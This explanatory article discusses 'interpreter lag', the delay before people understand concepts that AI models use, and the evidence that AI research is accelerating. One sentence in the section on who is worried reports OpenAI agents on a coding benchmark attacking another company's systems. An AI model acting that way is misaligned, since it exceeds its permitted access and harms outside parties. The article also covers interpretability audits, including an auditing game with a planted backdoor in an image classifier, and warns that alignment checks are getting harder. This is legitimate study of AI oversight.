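# Interpreter lag when AI research moves faster than people learn new concepts

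## What is interpreter lag?

Interpreter lag is the delay between an AI model starting to use a concept and people understanding it well enough to recognise and reason about it. The phrase is a description rather than an established term. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a model, whereas most testing looks only at the model's behaviour.

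Suppose a Go program finishes training able to judge corner positions by a pattern in the stones that no player has a name for. The program uses the pattern to win games, while players copy some of its odd-looking moves and argue about why they work. Three years later, strong players can point to the pattern in a position they have never seen and predict which side it favours. The interpreter lag for that concept is three years. If players copy the moves but never learn to recognise the pattern, the lag continues, however well they play.

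This lag does little harm in Go. It matters more for models that write software, run experiments and help build their own successors, because people who want to check such a model need some understanding of the concepts it uses. If a new model with further concepts arrives every year, a three-year lag means people are always learning the concepts of models that are no longer in use.

### What there is to read inside a model

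A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network does its task well, without anyone writing the steps it follows by hand. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than they are built (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025). When the network processes a sentence or an image, its units, called neurons, take on values. A representation is the pattern of values the network uses to encode something.

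A concept is a reusable category or pattern, such as "wheel", that a person or a model uses to sort cases and predict what follows. A feature is a model's internal representation of one concept. It is either a single neuron or a "direction", which is a fixed mixture of many neurons' values. Early work on image models found some features that were easy to interpret. Amodei describes a car detector that combines input from wheel detectors firing below the car with other visual signals.

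Language models were harder to interpret, because most of the neurons that Anthropic's researchers examined responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which the researchers called superposition. There are now two common ways to work around it. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, where each direction is a candidate feature. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from the model's internal activity.

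A probe learns from labelled examples, so it finds only what people already know how to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and can return a feature that nobody has a name for. Someone then has to read the passages that activate the feature and work out what they have in common.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 250 working years, so Anthropic has an AI system write descriptions of them. Many features need no study. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The hard cases are alien concepts, which a model uses consistently but for which people have no word or ready equivalent.

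### Olah's graph

The argument goes back to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted in November 2019. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the essay was his interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate".

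Olah's first reason for wanting to read models was auditing, which meant looking inside a model before release and, if it had learned the wrong thing, throwing it out and trying again. The team practised with a game in which one researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. It probably helps a good deal that the second researcher already has the concepts of dog, cat and rifle.

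To address whether this would keep working as models improved, Olah drew a graph of how readable models are as they grow stronger. The curve starts high with simple methods such as linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs and can be understood by reading the weights. It then dips because, on Olah's theory, mid-strength models lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires and use confused approximations instead. The curve rises again as capacity grows. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet, and expected the rise to last until about human-level performance. Olah expected the curve to fall after that, as the concepts became "still crisp but now quite alien".

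A confused concept is hard to read because there is no clean idea behind it, while an alien concept is clean but new to the reader. A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that taught itself by self-play, would sit on the graph. Olah called any answer wild speculation, but supposed that the program must have abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Further down the slope, Olah expected abstractions that are very useful to anyone who internalises them but take "more and more effort to understand". The term "lag" makes sense only if people can eventually learn alien concepts, because otherwise there would be a limit rather than a delay.

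Olah offered the final drop as a hypothesis, and the evidence for the climb before it came from image classifiers. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's essay about a year later, found this evidence weak. Filan wrote that the classifiers appear to use near-human concepts, but that it is hard to reason about these concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that activates a given neuron most strongly, they get bizarre pictures, which suggests they do not know what the neuron represents.

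Filan also distinguished between how hard a concept is to understand and how hard it is to extract, which the graph combines. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot read most ordinary human concepts off a brain's wiring. Filan used Go as a test case. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for some time, and players had changed their minds about corner play by watching them. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by studying the programs' internals, and could not tell whether the method had failed or nobody had tried very hard.

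In 2019 Olah imagined turning a whole network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original. Ambitions have since become more modest. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. A team with narrower aims has fewer concepts to learn, but it still has to understand those it needs to solve its problem.

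### Two reasons for hope

Hubinger followed the graph with two remarks, and whether interpreter lag is a serious problem depends largely on whether they hold up.

If the graph is right, interpretability stays useful up to AGI and perhaps not very far past it. Hubinger judged that "still pretty useful" for anyone who expects a continuous takeoff, a rise in AI capability without sudden jumps. The essay explains this only briefly, but the reasoning can be filled in. A model generation here means a new frontier model that differs enough from the last one that earlier findings need rechecking. Without sudden jumps, each generation goes only a little beyond the one before and brings only a few unfamiliar concepts. People learn those before the next generation arrives, so they already know most of the concepts in each new model. This plan, which is roughly how people learn mathematics, can be called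 incremental concept learning.

The weak point is the word "continuous", which describes the size of the steps but not the time between them. Raemon, a commenter on the essay, had found it helpful to talk about "continuous" and "hard" takeoff instead of "fast" and "slow" takeoff, which illustrates the problem because the new terms leave out speed. Progress can be smooth and still pack ten small steps into a year. A student given a term's mathematics lessons every afternoon couldn't keep up, even if the course had no gaps. People who expect progress like this usually expect it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Incremental concept learning therefore needs both small steps and enough calendar time between them, and a continuous takeoff guarantees only the small steps.

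In the other remark, which the essay marks as opinion, Hubinger suggested that the drop at the end of the graph is "just an artifact of using a human overseer". The curve shows how readable a model is to an unaided person. For an amplified overseer, meaning a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off somewhere high. This idea relies on what is now called AI-assisted interpretation, the use of AI systems to find, describe or teach what a model represents. Anthropic similarly argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace. However, someone then has to check the AI assistant's work.

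### Three delays

People who say that interpretability is falling behind may mean any of three things.

People who talk about interpreter lag may mean that the tools lag. Researchers can't simply reuse a sparse autoencoder or probe fitted to one model's activity on another model, so they have to train a new one. Testing methods also become outdated. In the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko writes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. More staff, money and computing power shorten this delay.

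People who talk about interpreter lag may mean that findings about a model arrive late. Researchers need months to study a model and write up the results, and by then its maker may have released a newer one. For example, the map of 30 million features describes Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic replaced long ago. How much this matters depends on how much of the map still applies to later models.

Or they may mean that people have not yet learned the concepts they need, and only this delay is interpreter lag. Suppose the tools are ready on the day a model comes out, and researchers study that model. A sparse autoencoder finds a feature and lists the fifty passages that activate it most strongly. When the researchers turn the feature up, the model's answers shift in a consistent way, so they know the feature does something. But they read the fifty passages and cannot see what the passages have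 in common. More computing power is not enough, because a person still has to learn a new concept.

### Who is worried now

The best-known statement of the general worry comes from Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that interpretability and model intelligence are in a race. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. But AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argued that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that they could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. In this account, interpretability is short of time. Capabilities have kept advancing since then. In September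 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as AGI.

But the race Amodei describes is mostly about tools. An MRI scan helps a doctor who already knows what a tumour looks like. If a model uses a concept that people haven't learned, researchers may get a clear picture of it and still not understand what they are seeing.

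Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has changed views within a year on how hard models are to check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that a model's help was useful for some transcripts only because they were long. By September 2026 Hubinger was writing that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps interpretability-based ones, to keep up. Axios quotes the remark in a story that also covers an incident in July, when OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The outside investigators had so much evidence that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". Hubinger's remark shows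 that checking has got harder, but not that unfamiliar concepts are the reason.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a June 2026 editorial in the journal *Science* that AI is becoming harder to understand. Liu Xia (2026), reporting for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, lists three trends that they think are responsible. First, AI systems increasingly design and optimise other AI systems, in "counterintuitive high-dimensional spaces" that people cannot follow. Second, AI systems increasingly deal with one another, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. Third, AI systems are learning about people faster than people are learning about them, an imbalance that TechRadar also stressed. Horvitz and West conclude that people have to keep the ability to question, audit and steer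 AI systems, as well as watch what they do. The editorial gives the opinion of two well-placed experts, and measurements of the gap have to come from other work.

Scientists face a similar problem with AI's discoveries. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) separates findings that AI has verified from findings that people understand. If AI's output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share they understand falls, even if they learn more each year than they did the year before. One proposed remedy is for any paper with an AI-found result to state whether a human can explain why the result holds. Another is to focus on understanding the findings that would do the most harm if they turned out to be wrong. Interpreters could likewise learn the dangerous alien concepts first and keep a list of the rest, but the length of that list would depend on how fast new models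 arrive.

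## Is AI research making new models arrive faster?

People can learn a model's concepts one generation at a time only if they have enough time between generations. "Faster" can mean that a company releases models more often, that its models gain more capability each month, or that its models start using more new concepts each month. Interpreter lag depends mostly on the number of new concepts, which nobody has measured. Release dates and capability are easier to track.

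### Time between releases

Anthropic is the most useful company to follow because outsiders have studied its pace most closely. The table lists its main Claude models since early 2024, leaving out the small, cheap ones. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the research group Epoch AI, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, records the day it adds a model's results, which can be a little later than the release. The date for Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which places the model's system card six weeks before 9 November.

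| Model | Release date | Months since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | October 2024 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 |
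| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by May 2026 | 1 or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 4 or 5 |

The average gap between releases was 3.5 months in 2024, 2.6 months in 2025 and 2.5 months in 2026. The jump in version numbers from 4.7 to 5.5 suggests that the list is missing at least one model from the summer of 2026, so that year's true average is probably shorter. Even so, releases have sped up only modestly.

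The answer also depends on what counts as a model generation. Opus 4.1 was a small step from Opus 4, and findings about one may well hold for the other. If only a change in the leading number counts, there is no clear speed-up, since Claude 4 came fourteen months after Claude 3 and the fifth series came at most sixteen months after that. Employees also use new models before their public release dates. Anthropic's chart of its progress marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the release.

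### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on capability comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

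METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a single index, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. When METR tried other versions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

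The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. 1.4 may be the more relevant number for someone who wants to understand frontier models in general.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the use of AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

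Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it couldn't show. The redacted evidence may be stronger than the index, but it isn't conclusive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

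Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes that the graph of public models could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend, and the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. If much of the rise was a jump, the future pace will be lower than the headline figure implies.

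Anthropic's own view was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

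The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level. The company reaches it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

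METR's estimate and the release table together give a rough idea of how much capability each release adds. Anthropic released a model every 3 months on average from March 2024 to September 2025, and every 2.4 months over the following year. Releases became about 1.25 times as frequent while capability rose 1.9 times as fast, so each release added about one and a half times as much capability as before. Any releases missing from the table would make that figure smaller. Incremental concept learning therefore has to cover larger steps, slightly more often.

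### The length of tasks

METR also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It measures length by timing skilled professionals on each task, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds on tasks of a given length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time, because the horizon is based on how long people take.

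Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's newest estimate is a doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That is nearly twice the earlier speed, which is similar to the AECI estimate. The two comparisons support each other only loosely, because they use different starting periods and METR's tests cover models from several companies.

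A doubling of a model's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

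Anthropic's figures fit this. Its best model could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, ninety-minute tasks a year later and twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. Part of the first year's gain came in the easy stretch that Fithian describes. Current models are far past that stretch, so it can't explain why METR's latest doubling time is so short.

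Another weakness is that most of the human times for long tasks are METR's estimates, because it is expensive to pay professionals to spend days on them. In the January 2026 set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so the November update needed new tasks.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that is harder to score. It had models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Working out what an unfamiliar feature represents is probably closer to these tasks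 than to fixing a bug. If so, AI may speed up building models before it speeds up understanding them.

### What the companies report

METR says the acceleration is happening because AI now does much of the work of AI research. The companies have published figures on this, but most measure effort or activity, and it is hard to estimate from them how much faster AI makes progress.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

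Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how an eightfold increase in code affects research. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Anthropic's staff don't fully agree that code quality has held up. Many of them think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now.

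Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts the estimate more strongly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, fourfold productivity would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its employees could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

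One of Anthropic's tests directly measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a large gain on a real research task, but people set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

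Anthropic has weaker evidence on how well models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, the test shows that the models improved but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

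OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI refers only to effort, and an agent can spend a day on something useless. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning.

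Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

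DeepMind's October report is the strongest evidence against a general acceleration, because the lab has tools similar to Anthropic's and measured the outcome as well as the activity. The report also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers combined. But on 29 November *The News International* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing changes since the October report, or help from AI that kept the index rising at its usual rate. The remark doesn't overturn the report, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support it.

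### Why the speed-up might not last

When the pace of progress doubles, people have half as much time to absorb the same amount. This time will keep shrinking if AI research keeps accelerating, but several writers doubt that the acceleration will continue.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) writes that a runaway process would require models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to make the next one bigger, and the process to lose no efficiency along the way. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction at every stage. Agents are good at improving one measure, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Improvements on paper also often fail to make a model more useful. Lambert therefore expects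 progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert made that forecast in March 2026, when he also expected at least a year of rapid progress. METR's assessment doesn't refute the forecast, because progress can become faster and still be linear. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, which counts against Lambert's view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thorough it was.

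In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. On this view, much of the help from AI goes into preventing a slowdown. Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but that was in September, before METR published its assessment. METR's assessment is evidence of a faster pace, but not of a process that feeds itself.

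*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the forecast lengths are 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A constant gap would not affect the rate of progress, but if the gap keeps widening, doubling times from benchmarks will overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

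### How far progress could be compressed

One of the most explicit forecasts comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, a company has one when it would rather keep its AIs and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs.

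Their simplest calculation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speedup from automation. It projects the models' "research taste", meaning their judgement about which experiments are worth running, and gives a date of July or September 2027 for the milestone. A fuller version includes the further speedup from automation. When the group keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027. The date is later if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026.

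Taking everything into account, all the forecasters think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

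The change came mostly from METR's assessment, which the group's model had not predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The group considered several explanations for the miss without settling on one, and it says it published quickly and may have made errors. Its dates depend heavily on a figure that METR says could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

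AI could also automate research soon without progress accelerating much afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions by breaking the feedback loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and the greater effort produces a more capable model. Davidson found the first stage much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in capability had recently brought a large rise in useful labour.

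The middle stage is less certain, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Anthropic has reached about double speed without running short of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson also thinks that some improvements may work only at larger scales of training, which would slow progress if companies couldn't keep adding computing power. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In a simple model of Davidson's, cited by Lifland and colleagues, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but the model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

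### What none of this counts

A model's capability is a poor measure of how many new concepts it has. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and reasoning models seem to be the cause. These models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in words, before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A model can improve this way without many new concepts, by applying familiar ones for longer and checking its work more carefully.

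The number of new concepts could also rise faster than these measures suggest. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a model could learn hundreds of unfamiliar patterns in protein chemistry and its score would hardly change. To measure new concepts per month, researchers would have to match the features of successive models, exclude those that carried over, and have people judge how many of the rest they already understood.

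## How quickly have people learned new concepts from machines?

Interpreter lag also depends on how fast people learn new concepts. Nobody seems to have measured this for the concepts inside a language model, so the evidence has to come from chess, Go and mathematics, where machines have found things that the best players and mathematicians missed.

### Four chess champions

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. In 2025, the journal *PNAS* published a later version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

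AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and plays towards the one it rates highest. To find concepts, Schut and colleagues compared this line with one from the same tree that the program rated clearly lower. They reasoned that if a concept explains the choice, the network should represent it more strongly along the higher-rated line.

They turned this into an optimisation problem. Let z⁺(t) stand for the neuron values in one layer of the network at move t of the better line, and z⁻(t) for the values at the same move of the worse line. The researchers looked for a vector v, a list with one weight per neuron, such that

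v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t.

The dot means multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the results. Many vectors satisfy the inequality, so the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. They reversed the inequality where AlphaZero seemed to prefer a line because it avoided something. They also added worse lines that branched off at later moves, to narrow the choice of vector further.

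Such a vector may still represent a familiar concept, or no particular concept. To improve their chances of finding a new one, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 60%.

They then checked whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared it with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

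The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

One of the surviving concepts shows why they are hard to name. In one position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack, but AlphaZero moves the queen back and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

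The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They had two hours to solve a first set unaided, one hour to study the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and two hours to solve a new set on the same concepts. They worked at home, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

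| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Puzzles seen, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 48 |

The fourth player's final score may be a misprint for 7 of 16, since the paper gives the gain as 6 percentage points. Either way, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. An hour for three or four concepts is 15 to 20 minutes each, which is very little time to learn ideas that players had missed for centuries.

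The results for individual concepts are more mixed. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because a simple calculation from those counts gives at least 0.3. With the larger error, the average gain would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but much less clearly.

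The study also had no control group. The researchers checked that random AlphaZero positions helped the AI students less than positions chosen for the concept, but they didn't repeat this check with people. A grandmaster who had spent an hour on random AlphaZero lines might also have improved, just by learning to expect odd moves. The researchers accept that this may explain part of the gain, though they think players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. With so few puzzles, differences in difficulty could also have affected the results.

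Most of the candidate concepts were filtered out because another AI couldn't learn them well enough from examples. Some of these were probably noise, but others may be real concepts that are hard to teach, and the grandmasters never saw them. Success on 8 of 13 concepts is therefore a poor guide to how well people would learn a typical concept in a network.

However, the researchers suspect that players would have learned more with more time or the chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero. They report no later test, so it is unclear whether the players remembered anything a month later or used the ideas in their own games.

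It is also unclear how much the players understood. One concept involves provoking a small weakness before carrying out a plan. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop so that Black pushed a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept and wrote intelligent comments on the plans, but the researchers admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

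The hour of study also leaves out most of the delay. DeepMind described AlphaZero in *Science* in 2018, but the first published method for extracting these concepts and teaching them came about five years later, in the October 2023 preprint. Players picked up some patterns from AlphaZero's games in the meantime. Most of those five years passed because the tools for teaching the concepts didn't exist yet, since learning from the puzzles took only an afternoon.

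### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go has a much larger record of people learning from machines, over several years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other leading players in 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

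According to Scientific American, the quality of professional Go players' moves stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. The profession as a whole therefore started to improve within about two years, though perhaps not enough to beat the programs consistently. Individual players may have learned faster, since the average over all professionals rises only as new ideas spread.

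Players also began to try unfamiliar moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that as play improved after AlphaGo, players made more moves that nobody had played before, which suggests that they were taking up new ideas and not just making fewer mistakes.

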